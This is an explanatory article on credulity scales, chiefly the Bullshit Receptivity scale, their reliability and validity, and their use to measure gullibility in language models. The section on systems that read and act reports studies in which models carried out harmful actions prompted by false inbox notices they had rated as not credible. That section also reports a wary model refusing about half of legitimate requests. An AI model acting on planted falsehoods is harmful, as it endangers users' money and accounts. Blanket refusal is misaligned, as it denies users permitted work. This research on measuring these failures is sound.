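# Using human credulity scales to measure gullibility in language models

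## What a credulity scale is, and why language models are being given one

A credulity scale is a psychological test of how readily a person finds meaning or truth in statements that lack it. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known one, the Bullshit Receptivity scale (BSR), which is built from random but grammatical strings of impressive words. Since 2023, researchers have given the BSR to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2026, a public benchmark has tested whether such models object to questions that make no sense.

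One sentence of the BSR reads "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". It is grammatical and uses real words, but nobody can say what would make it true. Participants rate how profound they find it, from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The instructions describe the items as statements "taken from relevant websites" and do not hint that they are meaningless. A rating of 1 suggests that the reader was not impressed, and a 4 or 5 is the gullible answer. In the first study, 279 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave the ten sentences an average rating of 2.6, and about a quarter of the students gave an average above 3.

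The benchmark, BullshitBench by Peter Gostev, uses questions instead of ratings. An invented example in its style is "How should we divide the credit for last quarter's faster software releases between our indentation style and the average length of our variable names?" The terms are real and the grammar is fine, but the credit cannot be divided that way. A gullible reply proposes a method for dividing it, while a sound reply contains pushback, telling the user outright that the question is nonsensical. A talk on the benchmark at AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, included one model's flat reply that the thing in question cannot be meaningfully measured. Google's Gemini conceded that the question did not strictly make sense, but then called both quantities "strong proxy variables" for engineering culture and code quality. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a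 grade for such mixed replies, "partial recognition", which falls between clear pushback and accepted nonsense.

### From the speaker to the listener

The word "bullshit" came into this research from philosophy. In *On Bullshit*, an essay that first appeared in 1986, Harry Frankfurt argued that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he aims to lead the listener away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true and conceals this lack of concern. Frankfurt illustrates humbug, which is closely related to bullshit, with a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers so that the audience will think him a patriot. The orator does not care whether they come away with correct beliefs about American history. Bullshit can also be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may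 be a perfect copy but is still at fault because of how it was made.

This definition describes something speakers do. Pennycook and colleagues cited it, and a program that shuffles buzzwords trivially meets it because the program has no concern for truth. But they were studying the person who receives the sentence, whom they called the "bullshittee", so they needed a description of the sentence itself. They defined bullshit as something that implies adequate meaning or truth but does not contain it. "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" fits this definition. The same words in the order "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract" do not, because no reader would take them for an attempt to communicate. Researchers call sentences like the first one pseudo-profound bullshit; pseudo-profound nonsense is a politer name.

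Another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, had already worked out a notion of bullshit that suits the listener's side better. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, he was interested in academic prose, and he located the defect in the text, whatever the author's state of mind. He was concerned with text that is unclarifiable, meaning that any attempt to make it clear produces something no longer recognisable as a version of what it said. An honest person can read such a text, believe it and repeat it. Cohen also offers a test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. A statement is unclear if adding or removing a "not" leaves it just as plausible. For example, "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena" sounds about as deep as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena".

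Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity*, argues that the BSR fits Cohen's notion of bullshit rather than Frankfurt's, because the random origin of the sentences doesn't explain how people respond to them. That seems right, since participants never learn that the sentences were randomly generated. Cohen's notion also simplifies the tester's job, because the tester has to show that an item cannot be made clear but doesn't have to establish what its author, human or machine, had in mind.

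### Four things called gullibility

Psychologists were studying gullibility long before the BSR. In 1949 Bertram Forer gave a class of psychology students a personality questionnaire and, a week later, handed each of them a supposedly individual profile. All the profiles contained the same thirteen vague statements, which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. Every student accepted at least eight of them, according to Pennycook and colleagues. Accepting flattering generalities as facts about oneself is not quite the same mistake as finding depth in a random sentence, though "gullible" covers both. A University of New South Wales explainer (UNSW, 2017) defines gullibility as a tendency to be easily manipulated into believing something untrue, and credulity as a willingness to believe unlikely propositions without evidence. Researchers who study language models use these words for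 at least four kinds of behaviour.

The BSR measures the tendency to find meaning in nonsense. Its test sentences make no claim definite enough to be false, so the reader's mistake is to think there is something to understand.

Believing a falsehood means accepting a clear claim that is wrong, such as a fabricated news story. Knowledge alone can be enough for a respondent to spot one. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated the credibility of 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false and 466 credible news items. All three rated the credible news more than two points higher on average on a seven-point scale. We can infer little from this about how the same models would rate a sentence about wholeness that no fact-checker has assessed.

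Going along with a bad premise means answering a question without objecting to what it takes for granted. The respondent may not believe the premise. People do this out of politeness or because they assume the questioner meant something sensible, and a model that has learned to be helpful may do the same. BullshitBench measures this behaviour, so a model could do badly on it because it did not notice the nonsense or because it did not mention it.

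Some psychologists use "credulity" for believing bad information and "gullibility" for acting on it, such as by clicking a phishing link, paying a fake invoice or handing over a password. A person may act without believing, for instance by hastily clicking a link in a message they distrust.

Whether these four go together, in people or in models, is a question for evidence. The shared name does not settle it.

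### Validity and reliability

Gullibility is what psychologists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Testers have to infer it from answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces its formal assessment to psychological tests of things like personality. If high BSR scores came mostly from people who tend to pick high ratings on any scale, the BSR would have poor construct validity as a test of gullibility.

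A more modest requirement is reliability, the consistency of a score across items, occasions or graders. The usual measure of consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha. For a test of *k* items,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If answers to different items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to every item, alpha is 1. In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, the ten-item BSR had an alpha of .82, which counts as good. A three-item numeracy test in the same study had an alpha of only .47, partly because it had so few items. Alpha depends on the population as well as the test, and the same ten BSR items gave .89 in a later sample that the researchers recruited online. A value obtained from people therefore does not transfer to language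 models. A high alpha also does not establish validity, because respondents who rate everything highly are very consistent.

Researchers work out what a reliable score means by looking at what it correlates with. The correlation coefficient *r* measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Pennycook and colleagues found *r* = −.33 between the BSR and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of word problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who resisted the tempting answers tended to find the nonsense less profound. The two scores shared only about 11 per cent of their variation (the square of *r*), so there were many exceptions.

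Convergent evidence is a correlation between the score and something it ought to track. One example comes from the Gullibility Scale, a twelve-item questionnaire in which people describe themselves. In *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*, George, Teunisse and Case (2020) gave it to 219 psychology students and six weeks later sent them simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages thieves use to steal passwords. Students who clicked on a link had scored significantly higher on the scale. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires, because the students' view of themselves could not have caused the clicks.

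Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not simply track something else. *I should have known better* (Teunisse, Case and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Gullibility Scale, compared scam victims with members of the Skeptics Society and also checked gullibility against trust. Gullibility and trust turned out to be distinct, which is evidence that the scale does not simply measure trust.

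The same logic applies to benchmarks for models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, whose scores should correlate. But if MATH correlates just as well with a geography quiz, there is little reason to think that either benchmark measures anything specifically mathematical. This problem arises in practice because models that are better at one task are often better at most others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of fifty-six benchmarks, acknowledges that its discriminant tests do not account for this single dominant dimension of general ability. A benchmark of nonsense detection could likewise turn out to measure a model's general ability.

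### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a large neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In a process called sampling, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. The same model can therefore rate a sentence 3 on one run and 4 on the next.

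In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave BSR sentences to GPT-4 and several smaller models. They read a single token as the rating, repeated every experiment twenty times, and tried temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7. They also varied the prompt. One version reproduced the instructions given to human participants, while others included worked examples (few-shot prompts) or instructed the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompts). Temperature made no significant difference, but the prompt did for GPT-4, whose ratings of the nonsense fell to about the human level when the prompt included examples. Human answers also shift with wording, but researchers can't erase a participant's memory and repeat the test many times under different instructions. A model's score is always measured under a particular prompt,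 so a report of the score is incomplete without that prompt.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which includes both earnest mysticism and mockery of it. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies, and many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and the model is adjusted towards the kind they prefer. If raters prefer an accommodating tone, this could teach a model to accommodate nonsense. Herrera-Berg and colleagues found a hint of this effect: the version of Meta's Llama-2 with RLHF gave higher profundity ratings than the version without it. But they compared only one pair of models, and the ratings rose for every type of statement, as they would if RLHF had only made the model more likely to give high ratings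 in general.

Many recent models are also trained to reason by writing out long working before they answer. The evidence so far does not suggest that this makes them harder to fool, although in people a disposition to stop and check goes with lower BSR scores. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer, and found that fine-tuning for reasoning often made models worse at declining to answer. Arena reports that more thinking does not reliably improve performance on BullshitBench and worsens it in several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards a model for solving whatever problem it gets, so the extra effort goes into constructing an answer rather than checking whether the question deserves one. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture about training based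 on benchmark scores.

### Why credulity matters in systems that read and act

A chatbot does little harm by rating "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as very profound, but the rating might indicate gullibility in a system that relies on other people's text. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog? (2026)* reports that two reasoning models were given multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the option picked by a predictor described as right 25 per cent of the time. That accuracy is no better than chance, so the pick carries no information, yet both models' answers shifted substantially towards it. They did so even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0 per cent, which means the pick is certain to be wrong. This may not be trust in any interesting sense, since the appearance of a letter in the prompt could itself influence the answer, but the effect is the same for a user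 who depends on that answer.

Credulity matters more when a model has tools that can send a message or make a payment. Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices like those an assistant might find in an inbox, about payments, passwords, schedules and procedures, and paired each with a legitimate counterpart. Five models rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received simulated tools and a user's request to act on the notice. The models still took the harmful action on notices they had just rated 3 or lower, at rates from 27 per cent (Gemini-3.6-Flash) to 99 per cent (Qwen3-14B). The researchers call this the belief-action gap, where "belief" means only the rating the model expresses.

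Making a model warier does not by itself solve the problem, because a warier model may also complete fewer legitimate requests. A simple forewarning cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's rate of harmful actions across all the false notices from 29 to 7 per cent, but also cut its completion of the legitimate requests from 89 to 48 per cent. A test that counted only harmful actions would have made the forewarning look like a clear success.

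## Writing nonsense items and showing that the scale is reliable

A test of receptivity needs sentences that seem to mean something but do not. Anyone who writes such sentences by hand may accidentally give them some meaning, so Pennycook and colleagues took theirs from two websites that assemble sentences at random. The first, Wisdom of Chopra, combines words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a popular writer on alternative medicine, into grammatical sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The second, Seb Pearce's New Age Bullshit Generator, works the same way with a list of profound-sounding words that Pearce compiled. Its sentences tend to be longer, and one includes the phrase "a self-aware blossoming of being that will align us with the nexus itself".

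### Making the sentences

Both programs keep the grammar intact, which the test requires. In the scrambled version of "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", the impressive words no longer look like an attempt to communicate, so a low rating would show only that the respondent can recognise an English sentence. Pennycook and colleagues offered this contrast as an argument but did not ask participants to rate scrambled strings, so we cannot tell from their studies how much of a rating comes from the syntax and how much from the vocabulary.

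There is some direct evidence that the vocabulary of the BSR items gives them the tone their designers wanted. In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit* (Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, 2020), 200 Americans rated how profound ten BSR sentences sounded, meaning how far they seemed to concern the meaning or nature of existence. The average was 3.68 out of 5, compared with 1.93 for ten sentences of scientific nonsense, which the researchers had made by replacing the central words of physical laws with random terms from a physics glossary. In the main studies, 1,948 people rated how profound such sentences actually were, and the average was lower, at 2.75. The two questions and the two groups of people differed, but the gap suggests that some readers notice the lofty tone without finding the sentences profound.

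In a commentary titled *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Dalton (2016) questioned whether the sentences are all meaningless. Pennycook's group replied that a computer algorithm had produced much of the material with no concern for meaning, truth or profundity, according to *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues, 2018). Bainbridge and colleagues accept that a single sentence could be meaningful by chance, but they consider it highly unlikely that the sentences as a whole are.

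That defence works for the set as a whole, but some items are emptier than others. Turpin, Walker and colleagues print all thirty sentences of the longest version of the scale in *Bullshit Makes the Art Grow Profounder*. "The invisible is beyond new timelessness" cannot be paraphrased. "Your consciousness gives rise to a jumble of neural networks" is easier, since a reader could take it to mean that minds produce brains rather than the reverse. "Today, science tells us that the essence of nature is joy" is close to a plain falsehood about science. A person who rates it highly may have believed a false claim, which is a different mistake from finding depth where there is none. Random generation is a good source of candidate items, but somebody still has to read them. A tester can use Cohen's two tests, which are trying to restate the sentence clearly and adding a "not" to see whether it becomes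 any less plausible.

### From ratings to a score

The instructions tell participants that the researchers are interested in "how people experience the profound". They ask participants to read each statement, "take a moment to think about what it might mean", and then rate how profound it is. They define "profound" as "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance".

This wording encourages a charitable reading because it implies that each statement might mean something. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume statements in a psychology study are meant to convey something. They deliberately gave no warning, because people often encounter nonsense without one in everyday life. This makes the test more realistic, but a high rating can then reflect trust in the researchers as well as a failure to notice that a sentence is meaningless.

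Between the two extremes of the scale, a 2 means "somewhat", a 3 "fairly" and a 4 "definitely" profound. A participant's BSR score is the mean of their ratings. Someone who gives five sentences a 1 and the other five a 4 scores 2.5, and so does someone who gives five 2s and five 3s. The score therefore doesn't show that the first person rejected half of the items outright while the second rejected none.

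Bainbridge and colleagues criticise the response scale as lopsided because only one of its five options lets participants say that a sentence is not profound. The midpoint means "fairly profound", whereas on many questionnaires it means "neither". A participant who clicked at random would therefore average about 3 and look more gullible than the typical student in the first study. In their own studies, Bainbridge and colleagues instead asked participants whether they agreed that each statement was profound, and offered two degrees of disagreement and two of agreement.

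### The first two studies

For Study 1, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 280 Waterloo undergraduates whose first language was English, and dropped one who had skipped many questions. The students took several tests of reasoning and ability before rating the ten sentences. Ninety-nine failed an attention check that asked them to ignore a list of hobbies and type a set phrase. The results were similar without these students, so the researchers kept them in the analysis.

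All ten sentences had mean ratings significantly above 2, and only 18 per cent of the students averaged below 2. The researchers concluded that the students had largely failed to detect the nonsense. The data fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because Study 1 included no meaningful sentences for comparison. Motivational quotations averaged only 3.05 and 3.13 in the group's later studies, which makes a mean of 2.6 for nonsense seem less high.

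For Study 2, the researchers turned to a different population. They recruited 198 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and removed eleven who admitted to answering at random. The remaining 187 people rated twenty generated sentences and then a new set of items, ten of Chopra's own tweets. The researchers had picked tweets that seemed vague and did not tell participants who had written them. The table gives the correlations between BSR scores and the other measures in both studies. The Study 2 column uses all thirty statements.

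| Measure | Study 1 (279 students) | Study 2 (187 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | −.33 | – |
| Heuristics and biases problems | −.28 | −.34 |
| Verbal intelligence | −.37 | −.30 |
| Numeracy | −.13 | −.25 |
| Fluid intelligence | – | −.27 |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | – | −.13 (not significant) |
| Faith in intuition | – | .30 |
| Ontological confusions | .31 | .45 |
| Religious belief | .27 | .27 |
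| Paranormal belief | – | .35 |

Like the problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test, each heuristics and biases problem has a tempting wrong answer. Ontological confusions are category mistakes, such as taking "A rock lives for a long time" to be literally true.

These correlations are convergent evidence, since people who find meaning in nonsense should also tend to accept tempting wrong answers and take metaphors literally. But something other than gullibility could also explain them. For example, the verbal intelligence test asked students to pick the word closest in meaning to a given word, and people who know more precisely what words mean should find it easier to see that the words in a BSR sentence do not fit together. The correlation of −.37 with verbal intelligence is therefore consistent both with the scale working and with it being partly a vocabulary test.

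The weaker correlation with numeracy in Study 1 needs some care, because the three-item numeracy test had an alpha of only .47, and an unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(α₁ × α₂)

Correcting the numeracy correlation for unreliability gives −.13 / √(.82 × .47), or about −.21. The same correction gives about −.42 for cognitive reflection and about −.51 for verbal intelligence. Poor reliability explains part of the weak result for numeracy, but the corrected correlation is still much weaker than the other two.

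Study 2 also reversed the order of the tasks, so participants rated the sentences before they saw any reasoning problems. The correlations were broadly similar to those in Study 1, which makes it unlikely that the reasoning problems had produced the earlier result, for instance by tiring some students or putting others on their guard.

In Study 2, ratings of the generated sentences correlated at .88 with ratings of the tweets. The two sets had alphas of .93 and .89, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is about .97, and participants ranked in almost the same order on both sets. Pennycook and colleagues merged them into a single thirty-item scale with an alpha of .96. The scores therefore do not depend on some peculiarity of computer-generated text.

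The correlation does not show that the tweets are as empty as the generated sentences. One of the generators used Chopra's own vocabulary, so the two sets resembled each other, and participants who tend to give high ratings would have rated both sets highly. The correlation also doesn't reflect differences in average rating, and participants rated the tweets higher (2.77 on average, against 2.46), so they may have noticed some meaning in them. Bainbridge and colleagues left the tweets out of their own studies because Chopra presumably meant to convey something.

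### Consistency and structure

The alpha of .82 in Study 1 is fairly typical of the ten-item scale, though values vary between samples. In *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016) obtained .87, also with ten sentences, and a nearly identical mean rating of 2.66. By contrast, *The Relationship between Bullshit Receptivity and Willingness to Share Misinformation*, a study of misinformation about climate change, reports an alpha of .654 for ten such sentences, which is usually interpreted to mean that about a third of the variation in scores was noise.

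Longer versions look more reliable partly because they are longer. If a tester multiplies the number of items by *n* and the new items are as good as the old ones, the expected alpha is

α(new) = *n*α / (1 + (*n* − 1)α).

Given a reliability of .82 for ten items, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts about .90 for twenty items and .93 for thirty. The observed values in Study 2 were .93 and .96. The extra length alone would therefore explain most of the improvement over Study 1, and the rest may come from the different sample.

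Alpha also doesn't show whether a scale measures a single thing. Suppose a ten-item test has five items about angels and five about quantum physics, and answers correlate at .6 within each group and at zero between groups. The test measures two unrelated things, but its alpha is about .78, which many researchers would accept.

A stricter check is to split the items into the two halves that agree least. This minimum split-half reliability would be zero in the angels-and-physics test. Bainbridge and colleagues calculated it for nonsense sentences in two student samples. In the first, 140 students in Melbourne rated twelve sentences, and the minimum was .77, with an alpha of .85. In the second, 157 students at York University in Canada rated thirty sentences, and the minimum was .63, with an alpha of .89. Both minimums are far enough from zero to suggest that the items share a common factor.

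The drop from .77 to .63 is still worth explaining. By the formula for longer tests, an alpha of .85 for twelve items should have risen to about .93 for thirty, but the second study reached only .89, so the larger set was evidently less uniform. All twelve sentences in the first study came from Wisdom of Chopra, while the second study also used sentences from Pearce's generator. The two programs may produce slightly different kinds of nonsense, but this is only a guess because the samples also differed.

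Factor analysis examines structure more directly, by looking for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among the items. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers specify the factors in advance and check how well the resulting model fits the data. Two common measures of fit are the CFI and the RMSEA. A CFI above .90 is acceptable and one above .95 is satisfactory. Lower RMSEA values indicate better fit, and values under .08 are acceptable.

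Evans and colleagues ran a factor analysis on ten BSR sentences and their own ten sentences of scientific nonsense. A model with one factor for all twenty items fitted poorly, with a CFI of .81 and an RMSEA of .085. A model with two correlated factors, one for each kind of nonsense, fitted much better, with a CFI of .95 and an RMSEA of .043. The BSR items therefore have something in common that they do not share with the scientific items.

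Participants rated the BSR sentences for profundity and the scientific ones for truthfulness, so some of the separation between the factors could come from the different questions rather than the different kinds of sentence. The comparison also does not show whether the BSR items would split into separate factors if researchers analysed them alone.

Rodríguez-Fuentes, Sepúlveda-Páez and Ferrer-Urbina, in *Scale of sensitivity to bullshit*, argue that the existing instruments are few, came out of experiments or were put together ad hoc, and lack adequate psychometric support. They developed a fourteen-item alternative, explored its structure with 118 adults, and then tested it with 603 more. Its two dimensions, Sense and Nonsense, cover sentences with and without an intended meaning. They also report that the scale has the same structure for men and women, which a researcher needs to know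 before comparing the two groups' scores.

Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, gave this newer scale to 634 people in Chile, nearly all university students. The model fitted acceptably (CFI = .943, RMSEA = .061). The response options run from "Nonsense" to "A lot of sense", so participants learn from the form that some of the sentences may be meaningless. The BSR contains no such hint, and that difference alone could lead a person to score low on the newer scale and high on the BSR.

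Item response theory models how the probability of each answer to an item changes with the respondent's level of the trait, so it could show which items separate the very gullible from the moderately gullible and which separate nobody. No one seems to have published such an analysis of the BSR, but *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale* applied item-response models and factor analysis to a test of whether people's choices change with the wording of a problem. Earlier work had assumed that the scale was valid and reliable, but the paper concluded that it performs poorly among university students and that nobody should use it in its current version.

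### The wider evidence

By 2025 there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from separate studies. In *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 451 articles and ran twelve meta-analyses on those that met their criteria. These covered 46 experiments from 26 articles published between 2015 and 2023, with more than 13,600 participants, according to Dolan (2025) in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*.

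The correlations had the same directions as in the original studies. Receptivity correlated positively with religious and paranormal belief, belief in conspiracy theories and faith in intuition, and negatively with cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability. The strongest negative correlation was with cognitive reflection. One of the most robust findings was that people who rated nonsense highly also rated motivational quotations highly. This complicates the scale's use as a test of gullibility, because scores should not rise just because a respondent likes such quotations.

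Dolan also reports that the researchers acknowledge using slightly different versions of the BSR across experiments and collecting most of their data in Canada and the United States. Critics have questioned the reliability of both the BSR and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and have pointed to their overlap with other abilities such as numeracy. For the BSR, the criticism is only partly fair, because most of the alphas above are good and the .654 looks like an exception. The doubts are more justified for the scale's structure, which few researchers have examined, and for its stability. Each of these coefficients comes from a single sitting, so it cannot be used to judge whether a person's score would be similar a month later.

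The consistent direction of an effect across many experiments is also little guide to its size in a particular group. Bainbridge and colleagues, who describe their two studies as the first independent replications, found weaker correlations between nonsense ratings and ability than the original research did. Cognitive reflection correlated with nonsense ratings at −.10 in Melbourne, which was not statistically significant, and at −.19 at York. They suggest that the true correlations may be smaller than first reported, or that their balanced response scale lowered the correlations they measured.

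The correlations can also differ between countries. In *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs*, about 200 Americans and 200 Japanese people rated the sentences in their own languages. The two groups did not differ significantly in receptivity. Receptivity correlated with cognitive reflection at −.38 among the Americans, but the researchers found no such association in Japan. In both countries, people who found the nonsense profound were also more likely to see patterns where there were none. A tester who uses the scale with a new population therefore has to check its correlations again, even if the average score is similar to earlier ones.

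### Other tests of credulity

The BSR is one of several measures of gullibility. Respondents do quite different tasks on each measure, and each can produce a high score for its own reason other than gullibility.

| Instrument | What the respondent does | Gullible answer | Another possible reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | Rates how profound a random sentence is | A high rating | Generous use of the rating scale |
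| Forer's personality sketch | Judges how well a vague description fits | Accepting it as a personal portrait | The description is true of most people |
| Self-report scale | Says how easily fooled he or she is | Admitting to being gullible | Unusual candour |
| Misinformation test | Judges true and false headlines | Calling a false headline true | Ignorance of the topic |
| Overclaiming questionnaire | Says how familiar a list of terms is, some of them invented | Claiming to know an invented term | Confusion with a similar real term |
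| General nonsense scale | Judges empty statements on everyday topics | Accepting them | Reading a sensible claim into vague words |

Forer's sketches show how easily a whole class can be fooled, but they are a poor tool for comparing individuals. A typical line was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Most people do want that, so a student who accepted the line was right about its content but mistaken in thinking that the sketch described one student in particular. According to Pennycook and colleagues, all the students judged the questionnaire a good or perfect instrument for measuring personality, and a test that fools everyone cannot rank people. The test would also be hard to adapt for a language model, because it needs a respondent with a life and a character for the sketch to describe.

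Self-report scales are quick, but they rely on people's insight into their own weaknesses. Dolan (2025), in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*, describes research in which the people worst at spotting pseudo-profound nonsense often believed they were better at it than others. If that is common, some of the most gullible respondents will describe themselves as hard to fool. Self-reports still have some predictive value, since the students who clicked on simulated phishing links had scored higher on the Gullibility Scale six weeks earlier. In *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, a self-report measure of credulity correlated with conspiracy beliefs at .23 and with cognitive reflection at only −.12. The second correlation is much weaker than the −.33 that Pennycook and colleagues found for the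 BSR. The two kinds of test may measure different traits, or the gap may arise only because a self-description has less in common with a reasoning test than a rating task does.

An advantage of misinformation tests is that every item has a correct answer. Puebla and colleagues showed participants 32 headlines about COVID-19 that Chilean fact-checkers had verified, half of them true. Participants called only about 9 per cent of the false headlines true, and this success made it harder to distinguish one participant from another. Their scores for telling true headlines from false ones correlated at only .40 between the odd-numbered and even-numbered items. An easy test can therefore be unreliable even when its correct answers are well established.

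In the same study, people who found more sense in the nonsense sentences also accepted more of the false headlines, with a correlation of .28. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, likewise found that people with higher BSR scores were more likely to judge misinformation true. The relation is modest, perhaps because recognising a false headline depends partly on knowledge that isn't needed to recognise "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as nonsense.

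Like the BSR, overclaiming questionnaires use made-up material, but they ask what respondents know rather than how profound a statement is. Respondents might rate their familiarity with a list of scientific terms, most of them real and a few invented. The real terms serve as control items. Someone who claims to know every term may just have a low threshold for saying yes, while someone who claims the invented terms as readily as the real ones cannot tell them apart. People may also claim terms they have never heard of to look well informed.

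The remaining designs use nonsense about other subjects. Čavojová, Brezina and Jurkovič (2020) wrote a general scale with statements about health, relationships, economics and politics. Evans and colleagues report that its scores correlated with the BSR at about .60, as did scores on their own scientific nonsense. A correlation of .60 means that two scales share about 36 per cent of their variation. This suggests a general receptivity to nonsense, but many people could still see through mystical language and fall for technical language, or the reverse.

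Littrell (2026), in *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, applied the approach to empty business jargon, developing a scale in four studies with 1,018 participants. Receptivity to the jargon was distinct from a general liking for corporate speech, and people who scored higher made worse work-related decisions. The questions in BullshitBench are much closer to the vocabulary of management than to that of mysticism, so Littrell's scale may be the more natural human counterpart for that kind of test.

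## Separating gullibility from a habit of giving high ratings

A person who gives ten nonsense sentences an average rating of 4 gets a BSR score of 4, whether they failed to notice that the sentences are empty or simply give a 4 to most things. Pennycook and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and proposed two mechanisms that could produce a high score.

One possible reason people rate nonsense highly is response bias, a tendency to expect statements to be true or meaningful before examining them. Pennycook's group drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued, following Spinoza, that people have to believe a statement to understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. In one of Gilbert's experiments, people under mental strain came to believe information that the researchers had labelled as false. His experiments used meaningful claims, so they left open whether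 people also initially believe nonsense. Response bias would raise a person's ratings of all statements, not only nonsense.

The second mechanism is a failure to detect nonsense. Readers mistake vagueness for depth because nothing prompts them to look more closely. Pennycook's group quotes the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, who wrote that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

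A tester needs control items as well as nonsense items to separate gullibility from a habit of giving high ratings. Suppose two people both rate the nonsense 3.5 on average. If one rates genuine sayings 4.8 and the other rates them 3.5, the first is a generous rater who can tell the two kinds of statement apart, and the second shows no sign of doing so. The comparison of Llama-2 with and without RLHF was hard to interpret because the RLHF version gave higher ratings to every type of statement.

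### Quotations and mundane statements

In Study 3, 114 Americans from Mechanical Turk rated forty statements in random order. Twenty were the original BSR sentences and the Chopra tweets. Ten were motivational quotations in plain language, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", which a reader might reasonably find profound. The last ten were mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", which are clear and true but not deep. A high rating for one of these suggests that the participant gives high ratings freely.

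Participants then worked through the heuristics and biases problems. Study 4 repeated the exercise with 232 people and a simpler set of ten BSR sentences and ten quotations. (The paper also gives the sample size as 217, but its percentages and statistical tests fit 232.) The table shows the average ratings and how each correlated with the number of problems solved.

| Statements | Mean, Study 3 | Mean, Study 4 | Correlation with reasoning, Study 3 | Correlation with reasoning, Study 4 |
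|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 2.72 | 2.29 | −.33 | −.21 |
| Motivational quotations | 3.05 | 3.13 | −.12 (not significant) | −.14 |
| Mundane statements | 1.44 | – | −.24 | – |
| Quotations minus nonsense | 0.33 | 0.84 | .23 | .10 (not significant) |

Four-fifths of all ratings of the mundane statements were 1s, and 52 people gave every one of these statements a 1. But 22 people found them at least somewhat profound, and their ratings were high enough to make them statistical outliers. These 22 also rated the nonsense higher than other participants did and solved fewer of the reasoning problems. They rated the quotations higher too, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

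Pennycook and colleagues suggest that this group had a response bias towards finding things profound. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern, because someone who clicks around the middle of the scale will rate a statement about babies needing attention as fairly profound and will also do badly on reasoning problems. The researchers had already removed eleven people who admitted to answering at random, but others may not have admitted it. Whichever explanation is right, excluding these 22 people, a fifth of the sample, shrank the correlation between reasoning and ratings of the mundane statements from −.24 to −.08.

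To measure sensitivity, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating of the nonsense from their average rating of the quotations. In Study 3 this difference score correlated with reasoning at .23. Better reasoners rated the nonsense lower without rating the quotations significantly lower, so they were not simply harsher about everything. In Study 4 the correlation was only .10 and not significant. Among the 134 people who did not know who Chopra was, it was .19 and significant, which raises the separate problem of familiarity.

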